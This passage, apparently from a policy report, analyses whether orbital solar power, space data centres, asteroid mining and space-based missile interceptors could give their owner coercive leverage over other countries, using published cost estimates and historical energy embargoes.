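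John Mankins, a former NASA official who devised the concept behind the first design, told SpaceNews that the assumptions were "the worst possible of the worst possible cases". He expected launch to be much cheaper by the 2040s, and would have used electric tugs to move the parts up from low orbit, avoiding the refuelling flights. He also complained to The Space Review that a baseline should be in the middle of the range, whereas every change NASA tested made the power cheaper. But an appendix to NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) includes a case with today's costs and technology, in which the two systems would cost about five times as much as in the baseline.

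Mankins is right that the result depends heavily on the inputs. When Rodgers and colleagues combined electric tugs, launch at $500 per kilogram, cells that convert 50% of sunlight, cheaper manufacturing and a 15-year lifetime, the price fell to 3 or 4 cents for the first design and 8 cents for the second. No single improvement was enough, and even with free launch, the first design's power would cost about 18 cents. A leader who built stations from lunar material would therefore also have to make the hardware cheaply.

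Launch at $500 per kilogram looks more plausible now than it did then. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) finds that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that continued, the price would fall from $1,500 to $500 after about five more doublings.

Che and colleagues tested NASA's designs in a model that finds the cheapest mix of power sources for the European grid. At 2020 costs, that mix included no orbital stations. At NASA's favourable costs for 2050, about one fourteenth as high, it included the first design, which replaced up to 80% of wind and solar power and cut the total cost of the system by 7 to 15%. The grid still needed hydrogen or other long-term storage for the seasons, and the cheapest mix never included the second design. Orbital power was worthwhile at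 up to about 14 times the cost of ground panels per kilowatt of capacity, because it runs all the time and needs few batteries.

### Tests and plans up to late 2026

The record for beamed power is more than 50 years old. In 1975, engineers at Goldstone in California sent microwaves over 1.54 km to a receiver that produced up to 30.4 kilowatts of electricity, according to *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (2026). A commercial station would have to deliver more than 60,000 times as much power over 23,000 times the distance.

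Tests of beaming power from orbit have been tiny. In May 2023 a team at the California Institute of Technology detected a microwave signal from its satellite experiment for 90 seconds. Caltech Magazine's *Solar Power at All Hours* quotes the engineer Ali Hajimiri as saying this was "mostly about detection". The team then returned to laboratory work instead of immediately planning a second flight.

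Japan's OHISAMA satellite should send down about one kilowatt for a few minutes and then spend several days recharging, according to *Japanese satellite will beam solar power to Earth in 2025*. The launch slipped past 2025. By July 2026 the satellite was in final tests, and Koji Tanaka of the Japanese space agency compared the required aim to hitting a 3-centimetre target from a kilometre away (News On Japan's *Japan Targets Breakthrough in Race for Solar Power From Space*). From geostationary orbit, the same accuracy would keep the beam within a circle about a kilometre wide, accurate enough for a 6-km receiver.

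In China, a team at Xidian University has sent 1,180 watts over 100 metres, delivering 20.8% of the input power (Space Frontier Foundation, *Space Solar Power Expands Into Orbital Computing and AI Infrastructure*). The team wants to test in orbit next, though its chief calls the technical hurdles and costs staggering (Ling, 2026, *The Chinese scientists hoping to use a space solar plant*). The European Space Agency has funded feasibility work under a project called Solaris. Live Science's *'We're not a competitor to fusion. We are fusion'* (October 2026) lists the British company Space Solar among the groups in four countries that hope to launch tests within five years.

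Private firms have more ambitious schedules. Overview Energy, an American start-up, wants to shine infrared light on existing solar farms at night. In November 2025 it beamed power from a light aircraft to a receiver 5 km below (Jones (2025), in *Overview Energy exits stealth with airborne power beaming demo*), and it plans to do the same from low orbit in 2028.

Its competitor Virtus Solis signed a contract in September 2026 to supply a computing company with 100 megawatts for 20 years, through a receiver in Illinois. Power Online's *Virtus Solis Signs Landmark 20-Year Space Solar PPA With Brae Systems* reports that the company values the deal at multiple billions of dollars. A price of $2 billion would come to about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, or under 5 cents if it also covered an option to expand to 250 megawatts. Virtus Solis plans the first public demonstration of its technology for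 March 2027.

The US military is also paying for this work. The US Space Force gave Pulse Space a $40 million contract for laser power beaming (SatNews' *Pulse Space Secures $40 Million U.S. Space Force Contract* (2026)), and a Pentagon energy programme picked Katalyst to demonstrate beaming to remote locations (Jewett (2026), in *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*). Even 61 cents per kilowatt-hour may be attractive for an isolated base whose fuel arrives by convoy or aircraft, so military outposts could well be the first real customers.

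### When an energy supplier can coerce

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over a trading partner when it could stop the trade with little harm to itself and the partner would struggle to replace it. An energy supplier therefore has this power only if the buyer lacks good substitutes and would take a long time to switch, and the supplier can bear the lost sales.

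The 1973 oil embargo met these conditions better than most. That October, Arab exporters cut production and stopped sales to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel. Oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 within three months, so the exporters earned more by selling less. Japan and several European governments issued statements friendlier to the Arab side.

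But oil companies sent the embargoed countries oil from elsewhere, which spread the shortage around the world. The exporters lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. Israel had agreed to pull back from the Suez Canal by then, but it kept most of the territory the exporters wanted it to give up. Importing countries agreed to hold 90 days' worth of oil in reserve, and France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth to about three quarters by 1990.

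Russia had a stronger hold over Europe in 2021, when it supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas, much of it through fixed pipelines. It cut deliveries in stages during 2022 as European governments armed Ukraine. In August the price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and firms, and consumers used nearly a fifth less gas that winter. Germany opened its first liquefied gas terminal in December, less than a year after deciding to build one. The European Union kept supporting Ukraine. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, could not redirect most of the unsold gas, and in 2023 it made its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

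An orbital supplier would have one advantage over Gazprom, because it could cut off one customer and keep selling by pointing its beam at another that had a spare receiver and wanted the power. Overview Energy advertises satellites that can switch rapidly between receivers on different continents, and Tanaka expects the same of microwave stations.

The receiver, however, would be in the buyer's country, so the buyer's government could seize it and switch to a rival supplier that used the same frequency. In Overview's design, the receiver is an ordinary solar farm, so if the supplier cut off the beam, the buyer would lose only the power it got at night.

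The supplier might also depend on others for materials. Many high-performance space solar cells contain gallium, and Bajraktari warns in *AI+ Space* that China dominates the gallium supply and has "weaponized the periodic table". Here too, customers are working on substitutes. According to Space Frontier Foundation, the American satellite maker York has agreed to buy Solestial, which makes silicon solar cells for space.

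### Fifty stations and a cut-off

An economy about the size of the American one, with an output of $30 trillion and average electricity use of 500 gigawatts, would need 100 gigawatts from orbit to supply 20% of its electricity. That would take 50 stations of 2 gigawatts each. Together they would weigh 295,000 tonnes with NASA's first design, about 25 times as much as all of today's active satellites, or 500,000 tonnes with the second. The 50 receivers would cover about 1,400 km², a little less than Greater London.

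The lighter fleet would take about 3,500 Starship flights if electric tugs added 17% to the mass, as the NASA study assumes. If a lunar industry began with 1,000 tonnes of machines and doubled in mass eight times, it would weigh nearly as much as the fleet. The fleet would cost $13.8 trillion over its lifetime at NASA's baseline prices and about $700 billion in the favourable case.

If the owner switched off all 50 beams at once, the grid would suddenly lose 100 gigawatts. Grid operators keep only enough spare capacity running to cover the loss of a few gigawatts, so the power would probably fail across much of the country within seconds. Operators could restore the rest of the supply over the next day or so, but they would still be a fifth short and would have to ration electricity. If the shortage reduced economic output by a tenth, the country would lose about $8 billion a day.

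Reserves would greatly reduce the threat. Batteries holding 400 gigawatt-hours could carry the full load for four hours while gas plants started up. Building 100 gigawatts of standby gas plants might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, much less than the stations would cost. Running them for three months would burn about 40 billion cubic metres of gas, roughly a third of what American underground stores can hold. If this power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the cut-off would cost about $240 million a day, about one thirtieth of the loss without reserves.

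Meanwhile the buyer could build a permanent replacement. Supplying an average of 100 gigawatts would take 400 to 500 gigawatts of solar panels, plus storage, and China installed more than 250 gigawatts of panels in 2024. Nuclear plants take longer to build, but a reactor can run for 18 months or more on one load of fuel, so once built they are very hard to cut off.

In the long run, a supplier that cuts off orbital power can cost its customer no more than the difference in price between that power and the best substitute. If orbital power cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and ground power with storage cost 5, losing the orbital supply would cost this economy about $17.5 billion a year, or 0.06% of its output. No great power would give up territory, let alone its nuclear weapons, to avoid that loss.

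A supplier therefore has real leverage only for the months or years before substitutes arrive, and mainly over a buyer that has neglected its reserves. A small island state with no room for panels and no gas stores would be much more exposed than the economy in the example. A firm would struggle to use even this leverage, because the government that licenses its launches could order it to restore the supply.

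### If demand outgrows the ground

These figures assume that demand for electricity is similar to today's. A supporter of orbital leverage could reply that an industrial explosion might raise demand far beyond what countries could generate on their own land. *Here's the case for the US leading the harvesting of solar energy* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, contending that AI and advanced manufacturing need more electricity than the existing American grid can reliably supply.

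A limit on waste heat would give the owner of orbital stations less leverage than it might seem to. If governments capped waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight, ground panels could still supply about 120 times present energy use, but orbital stations only about 40 times. All the energy beamed down from orbit adds to what Earth already receives from the sun, and on NASA's figures about 1.5 units of microwave energy leave the antenna for every unit that reaches the grid. Ground panels on pale desert sand could supply roughly the same amount as orbital stations under the cap. The owner of the stations could avoid the limit by using the energy in orbit, perhaps for computing, but then it would have no electricity supply to cut off.

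Orbital power's smaller land requirement is a better reason to expect dependence on it. NASA's 6-km receiver delivers about 72 watts per square metre, day and night, while Binder's figure for panels covering all the land on Earth works out at about 40 watts per square metre. Crops could also grow beneath a receiver, because the mesh lets most of the sunlight through.

If Japan's energy use rose tenfold, for example, solar panels at Binder's density would cover more than a third of the country, most of which is mountainous. Receivers for orbital power would cover about a fifth. Japan could also float panels at sea, build reactors or import fuel made with solar power in Australia, but it would need these on an enormous scale and might find orbital power much cheaper. If a single owner then controlled all the stations, a cut-off could cripple the country until it built another supply. Robots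 might speed up that work if Japan had its own and enough power left to run them.

The states that a would-be dominator would most need to coerce are less vulnerable to this leverage. The United States, Russia and China all have vast areas of thinly populated land on which to build solar panels.

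## Computing and materials from space as leverage

An owner of solar collectors could also use the electricity in orbit and sell the products made with it. AI computing is the most likely first product, because a data centre takes in electricity and sends out data, which a laser or radio link can carry to the ground. NASA's design for an orbital power station loses 63% of its cells' electricity on the way to the grid, while a data centre beside the cells would lose perhaps a tenth.

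The best place for an orbital data center is a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in almost constant sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The owner also needs no land and avoids the wait for a grid connection, which can take up to five years in many American regions.

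### Heat, weight and broken chips

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by giving off infrared light. The radiator area it needs is

A = P / (εησT⁴),

where P is the heat in watts, T the radiator's temperature in kelvin and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, and η allows for objects that block its view of space. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses 0.9 for ε, 0.85 for η and a temperature of 350 K, or 77 °C. Each square metre then sheds about 650 watts, so one megawatt needs roughly 1,500 m². Turyshev's base case also counts the satellite's other equipment and the heat it absorbs from its surroundings. That raises the area to 2,500 m², about ten tennis courts, and the solar panels cover more than twice as much.

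Raising the radiator's temperature from 350 K (77 °C) to 400 K (127 °C) would cut its area by about 41%, but modern chips slow down at around 85 °C, so there is little room to do this. Forethought assumes a cooler radiator, at 40 °C, and counts both faces of the panel, which gives about 1,150 m² per megawatt.

The radiator area is manageable if the panels are light. Radiators like those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so shedding a megawatt would take 77 tonnes. Forethought estimates that thin carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, cutting the weight to about three to six tonnes. Nobody has yet flown such panels at this scale.

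Turyshev estimates that a whole satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, so a Starship carrying 100 tonnes could launch about two or three megawatts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Musk's far more optimistic assumption of 100 kilowatts per ton, or about 10 kilograms per kilowatt. In Forethought's model, even the lightest solar panels and radiators total 11 kilograms per kilowatt, not counting chips or structure. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by spreading the chips across the solar array and using the same panels as radiators.

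Radiation looks like a smaller problem, at least in low orbits. Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam and saw the first memory errors at 2.7 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 km. The chip had no permanent faults at 20 times the five-year dose. But radiation increases quickly with altitude. Within one or two years at 800 km, a chip with the same shielding would exceed the dose that caused the first errors. SpaceX plans to fly its computing satellites at 600 to 800 km, according to SpaceQ, so they may need thicker shielding.

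Chips are harder to replace in orbit. About 9% of the chips in a large data centre fail each year, and on the ground a technician replaces them. Failed chips in a satellite are not replaced, so at that rate it would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years while still carrying the solar panels and radiators needed for its original capacity.

The links between satellites also limit the kind of work the satellites can do. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's commercial laser links are far too slow for that. Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying satellites only hundreds of metres apart. Answering users' requests is easier, because a satellite can handle each one separately and the signal takes a few milliseconds to reach the ground.

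### Who is building what

SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, has the largest plan for computing in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised it to launch up to one million computing satellites under the name Starmind. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the plan "a fantasy" (ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, 2026). SpaceX itself warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability" (The Star, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026).

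The first model, AI1, should provide 120 kilowatts of computing and measure 70 metres across. A million of them would provide 120 gigawatts. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a higher total, which would require larger satellites.

SpaceX had asked the FCC (2026) to waive its usual deployment deadlines, and it received loose ones. They require a first satellite by November 2033, 10% of the fleet by 2035 and half by November 2038, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. If SpaceX only just met these deadlines with AI1 satellites, it would have 12 gigawatts in orbit in 2035. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) forecasts that data centres in the United States alone will need more than 100 gigawatts by then.

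Other projects are at the test or application stage. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototype satellites for Google's Project Suncatcher by early 2027. The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia chip in 2025, and hopes eventually to attach 40-megawatt modules to a central station. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 computing satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit, which have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

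### What it would cost

Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing in space and on Earth over five years, the expected life of a satellite. It assumed the hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place.

| Data centre | Total cost | Cost apart from computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
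| Ground, own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Orbit therefore becomes competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, which Forethought thinks Starship could reach if SpaceX flew each stage about ten times. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware.

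Turyshev's limit is stricter in one way, because it covers building the satellite as well as launching it. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and the ground alternative costs $11,200 per kilowatt, as in Forethought's cheapest ground case, launch and construction together can cost no more than $280 per kilogram. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, that leaves $180 for construction. Solar panels like Starlink's cost about $70 per kilogram in Forethought's model, but pumps and laser terminals would probably cost much more.

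Google's researchers set a target launch price of $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. They compared only the cost of power, and The Day After AI's *Google Explores Space-Based AI with 81-Satellite Solar Clusters* gives their result as $810 to $7,500 a year for each kilowatt in orbit, against $570 to $3,000 for electricity at American data centres, so only the cheaper satellite designs would compete.

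In October 2025 Musk predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. In May 2026 Forethought estimated three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule. It thought orbit was unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but might receive most new capacity at some point in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2031, and in its fast one, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Neither scenario includes transformative AI, which could speed up construction on the ground and in space.

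### Satellites from the Moon

SpaceX eventually wants to make most of each satellite on the Moon. Fortune (2026) describes factories that would take aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and import chips and some other parts from Earth. A mass driver would launch the finished satellites. NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base by 2032, according to Scientific American, and a satellite factory would presumably come later.

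Lunar factories could not make computing much cheaper. In Forethought's $100 case, everything except the computing hardware makes up 27% of the cost, so even free satellite bodies and free launch would save only about a quarter. Lunar factories would matter more for increasing the quantity of computing. Musk sees a path to launching a terawatt of computing a year from Earth. That would mean launching 10 million tonnes a year at his figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or 40 million tonnes at 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

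### What share would bring control

The high cost of chips also limits what an owner could gain by undercutting its competitors. In Forethought's best orbital case, computing costs 18% less than in the cheapest ground case. A rival shut out of orbit would pay 21% to 40% more than the owner, depending on how it powered its data centres. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the rival would be roughly seven months to a year behind. That delay could matter a great deal while AI was improving very fast. But a government that feared for its independence would surely pay 40% more to keep its own supply.

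An owner would need more than half of the world's working AI computing capacity, whether in orbit or on the ground, to have more than everyone else combined. Sending chips into orbit does not increase the world's supply of chips, so it would raise the owner's share only if rivals on the ground could not power all the chips they wanted to buy.

Suppose factories make enough chips each year to use 100 gigawatts, but new power supplies on the ground can run only 40 gigawatts' worth. A company with the only cheap rockets could buy the rest and run them in orbit. If chips last five years, it would own 60% of the world's AI computing after five years. If new power supplies on the ground could run 80 gigawatts' worth, its share would be 20%. Reaching 60% would take about 24,000 Starship flights a year if the orbiting hardware weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with the 145 flights a year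 that American regulators currently allow.

A power shortage this severe is unlikely to last in a large country. xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 122 days by installing its own gas generators. The solar panels China installed in 2024 could supply an average of 50 to 60 gigawatts, given enough batteries.

Chip supply is more likely to limit orbital computing, and Forethought expects it to do so once Starship flies often. The leader in space would then depend on chip factories on Earth. Most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan and use ASML's machines, so governments that could cut off the supply of chips would have leverage over the leader. Without new chips, its satellite fleet would lose about 9% of its capacity each year.

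SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, want to make their own chips at a plant called Terafab. *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* (Grush and Arroyo, 2026) gives its planned size as 100 million square feet, or more than nine square kilometres. If it succeeded, one group of companies would control both the rockets and a large supply of chips, a much stronger position than having either alone. The plant would still be on the ground in the United States, within the government's reach.

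A computing customer would also be easier to cut off than an electricity customer. The owner could lock the customer out by software and, while chips were scarce, rent the same chips to someone else, losing little money. For now SpaceX finds it profitable to sell even to a competitor. Anthropic, whose AI models compete with xAI's, is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

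A customer that suddenly lost this much capacity might need months to replace it. But it could keep copies of its models and move them to any other data centre with suitable chips. A government could protect essential services by keeping enough backup computers on its own territory to run them.

Orbital computing avoids the heat limit that constrains beamed power, so in the long run whoever controlled orbit could own most of the world's computing if demand exceeded what Earth could support. But ground panels could supply about 120 times present energy use within that limit, and matching that in orbit would take more than 90 billion tonnes of satellites at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. The owner would first need a space industry that could make its own chips.

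### Metals for Earth

Platinum and related metals are the usual candidates for export to Earth because they are valuable enough to justify the trip. Some metallic asteroids may contain tens of grams of platinum per tonne. At 50 grams per tonne, a miner would have to process 3.6 million tonnes of asteroid a year to match the roughly 180 tonnes of platinum that mines on Earth produce. Spacecraft have so far brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material.

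Large imports would also drive down the price. At an illustrative price of $50,000 a kilogram, the 180 tonnes of platinum mined each year are worth $9 billion. Suppose a space miner doubled the supply and the price fell to a quarter. It could fall that far because carmakers would not need twice as much platinum just because it was cheaper. The miner would then earn about $2.3 billion a year. Some mines on Earth would close, which would raise the price again and leave buyers more dependent on the supplier in space.

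Buyers of such metals have escaped dependence before. Russia supplied most of the world's palladium in the late 1990s, and interruptions to its exports helped push the price above $1,000 an ounce in January 2001. Carmakers redesigned their catalytic converters to use less palladium, and the price collapsed. Ford, which had stockpiled the metal near the peak, wrote off $1 billion. Platinum stockpiles would take up little room, since a year's mined output would fit in a cube about two metres across.

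Bulk materials are worth far more in space than on Earth. A tonne of steel sells for less than $1,000 on the ground, but launching it into low orbit costs about $1.5 million at today's prices and would still cost $100,000 if launch prices fell to $100 per kilogram. Metal or oxygen from the Moon could therefore be very valuable to someone building in orbit but almost worthless as an export to Earth. A company or state that owned lunar mines would do better to use most of the output in its own factories and satellites.

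## Space-based missile defence and nuclear deterrence

Missile interceptors would bring the owner of a space industry closer to dominating the Earth than anything else the industry could make, because they could weaken the nuclear threat that lets a rival refuse the owner's demands. Graham proposed satellites to intercept missiles in 1982, and the US government is now trying again with Golden Dome.

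### Where to stop a missile

In the boost phase, a long-range missile's motors burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, its warheads coast through space for another 20 to 30 minutes. They then fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

A missile is a good target in its boost phase because its exhaust is very bright and one hit can stop all its warheads before they separate. But a warhead may survive the hit and come down short of its target. Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study for the American Physical Society, warn that a North Korean warhead could land in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States.

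The midcourse phase gives the defender more time, but the missile can release decoys along with its warheads. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads during this phase. Lamb and colleagues expect American defences against long-range missiles to remain weak for the next 15 years, even against North Korea.

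Boost-phase interception avoids most decoys, but the interceptor has to start close to the missile. Ships and aircraft cannot get near enough to silos deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

### Why one missile takes hundreds of interceptors

Because satellites in low orbit keep moving, only a few interceptors would be near a given silo at any moment. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch.

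Suppose that an interceptor flies at speed v and has t seconds to reach the missile. It can then cover a circle of radius vt, which has an area of π(vt)². If the satellites cover every latitude up to L degrees north and south, they spread over an area of 4πR² sin L, where R is the Earth's radius. Dividing the second area by the first gives the absentee ratio,

A = 4R² sin L / (vt)².

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use this method with a small correction for the size of the missile field. They took it from a 1990 article by the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller.

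The available time t is the missile's burn time minus the time the defender needs to detect the launch, work out where the missile is going and fire. The table assumes that these steps take 30 seconds, interceptors fly at 4 km/s and they cover latitudes up to 45°.

| Missile burns for | Time left | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors in orbit per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 seconds | 215 seconds | 860 km | 156 |
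| 190 seconds | 160 seconds | 640 km | 281 |
| 170 seconds | 140 seconds | 560 km | 367 |
| 100 seconds | 70 seconds | 280 km | 1,468 |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 km | 7,990 |

Since the time is squared, halving it quadruples the number of interceptors needed. The real numbers would be higher, because the formula treats interceptors as reaching full speed instantly. It also provides for an average of only one interceptor within reach, so at some moments there would be none.

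Faster interceptors would reduce the number needed but would be much heavier. Lair and colleagues use equations by the physicist David Wright to estimate that a satellite carrying a 4 km/s interceptor would weigh 715 kg, most of it rocket, while one carrying an 8 km/s interceptor would weigh 5,420 kg. Doubling the interceptors' speed would cut the number of satellites to a quarter but nearly double the total mass in orbit.

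### Estimates for small attacks

Lamb and colleagues estimate that stopping one solid-fuel missile like North Korea's Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, would take about 1,600 interceptors. They assume that the defender spots the missile 30 seconds after launch, takes 15 more to work out its path and fires with no pause for a decision. The interceptor then has two minutes to reach the missile, and spends the first 40 seconds accelerating to 4 km/s.

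Stopping ten such missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if the defender allowed 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the launches were at least 200 seconds apart, new satellites would move into place between them and the defender could treat them as separate attacks, so an attacker would launch all the missiles at once.

These totals assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. They also leave out Alaska and the northern cities of the other states, because a missile aimed at those would have to be hit earlier. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, estimate that protecting the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors. Building and launching them would cost roughly $1 trillion.

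The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 7,800 satellites to fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years before drag from the thin air at 300 to 500 km pulled it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion, including $20 billion for operations.

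Part of the difference probably comes from assumptions about how quickly the defender fires. Lair and colleagues infer from their own model that the budget office assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds after launch, while the physicists' study assumed 45. A system that fast would leave almost no time for human judgement and might fire at a peaceful space launch.

In *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, the defence analyst Todd Harrison (2025) estimates that a space-based defence needs about 1,000 orbiting interceptors per missile, while ground-based defences typically need two to four. He compared two systems that would protect the United States similarly well against long-range missiles. The one based mainly in space would cost $2.4 trillion over 20 years, and the one based mainly on the ground $406 billion. But the space system would also protect American allies and forces worldwide.

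To reduce the number of interceptors needed, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), two members of the American Physical Society's study group, propose firing them as soon as a threat appears and correcting their course as the missile's path becomes clearer (*Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*). By the formula above, firing 15 seconds sooner would cut the number needed by about 18% against a missile that burns for 170 seconds, and by 32% against one that burns for 100. The interceptors would need engines with adjustable thrust, and the sensors would have to recognise a launch almost immediately, a problem Priedhorsky and Wells leave for later work.

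The estimates for an attack by ten missiles differ by a factor of about five, mostly because of different choices about timing and coverage. In all of them, defending against even a small attack requires thousands of interceptors.

### Brilliant Pebbles

The US Air Force began studying orbital interceptors in 1961. The best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, came out of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the late 1980s. Each "pebble" was a small interceptor that would have spotted missiles with its own sensors and rammed them. A "life jacket" around it supplied power and protection. The first phase of the planned defence included 4,600 pebbles.

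Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that this kind of defence would cost less than the missiles it could stop. They proposed a $1 billion trial with 100 pebbles. Their main target was the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads, and they assumed the defender would have about 600 seconds to hit it.

The 600-second assumption made the constellation look much smaller than it should have. Lair and colleagues calculate, from a space rocket based on the same missile, that the SS-18's main engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. The 600 seconds also included the time needed to release all ten warheads. If an interceptor arrived after 595 seconds, the missile would already have released nine of them. With 6 km/s interceptors and 30 seconds to fire, the formula gives about 11 pebbles per missile if the burn is taken to last 600 seconds, and 80 if it lasts 245.

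The hardware was also far from ready. When Boeing began work on interceptors in 1987, existing technology could have given one a speed of about 1 km/s. A failed test in 1992 was meant to try 2 km/s, a third of the speed Canavan and Teller's design required. The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

Designers expected a pebble to weigh around 45 kg, plus its life jacket. In 2025, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed "Brilliant Swarms", a system of 2,000 orbiting interceptors weighing 40 to 80 kg each, for about $25 billion. Wright concluded that they were far too light to carry enough propellant.

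Lair and colleagues also apply the method to today's missiles. Covering the 110 silos in China's Hami field, with one 4 km/s interceptor per missile and 30 seconds to fire, would take 27,319 satellites. These would cost $118 billion to deploy and $24 billion a year to maintain. Lair and colleagues price each interceptor at only $1.3 million before launch, which they call unrealistically cheap. At the budget office's $22 million per satellite, deployment would cost about $600 billion.

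A constellation to counter 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles would need only 2,646 satellites and cost $11 billion under the same low-cost assumptions. But this estimate includes hits up to 100 seconds after the main engines stop, by which time a missile could have released most of its warheads.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside analysts do not understand the design, but they have had little chance to. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings. The two totals cover different periods and possibly different systems, so they do not directly contradict each other.

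In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower aim than the one in Trump's original order, which covered attacks by Russia and China. The programme will prioritise defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The first stage, which should be finished by 2028, will mostly connect existing defences. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

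The final Golden Dome system may not include interceptors in orbit. In April 2026, Guetlein, who leads the program, told Congress that he would not build boost-phase interceptors unless they were affordable in large numbers (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026)). Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion in prizes, and they passed a first round of ground tests in August. Flight tests begin in 2027. Golden Dome's first large trials, also in 2026, focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

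General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, acknowledged the technical problems in 2025 but expected American companies to solve them. Funding may be a more immediate problem. Golden Dome's leadership warned the work would probably end without further funding (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*), and the Senate majority leader has said a planned $18 billion is unlikely to arrive. In November, the programme was still running on money from 2026 (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts that the programme will survive a change of president.

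None of this would protect the United States from Russia or China. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect in the foreseeable future of stopping a major attack by either country. The budget office also concluded that both could overwhelm the 7,800 satellites it analysed with the missiles they already have.

### If interceptors became a hundred times cheaper

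Those judgements are based on an industry roughly like today's. The budget office's design uses 780 satellites for each missile it has to intercept, so intercepting 400 missiles launched together would take 312,000 satellites, about 28 times as many as Starlink has now. For comparison, China's three new silo fields have room for 320 missiles. At $22 million each, the satellites would cost about $6.9 trillion to deploy and almost $1.4 trillion a year to replace.

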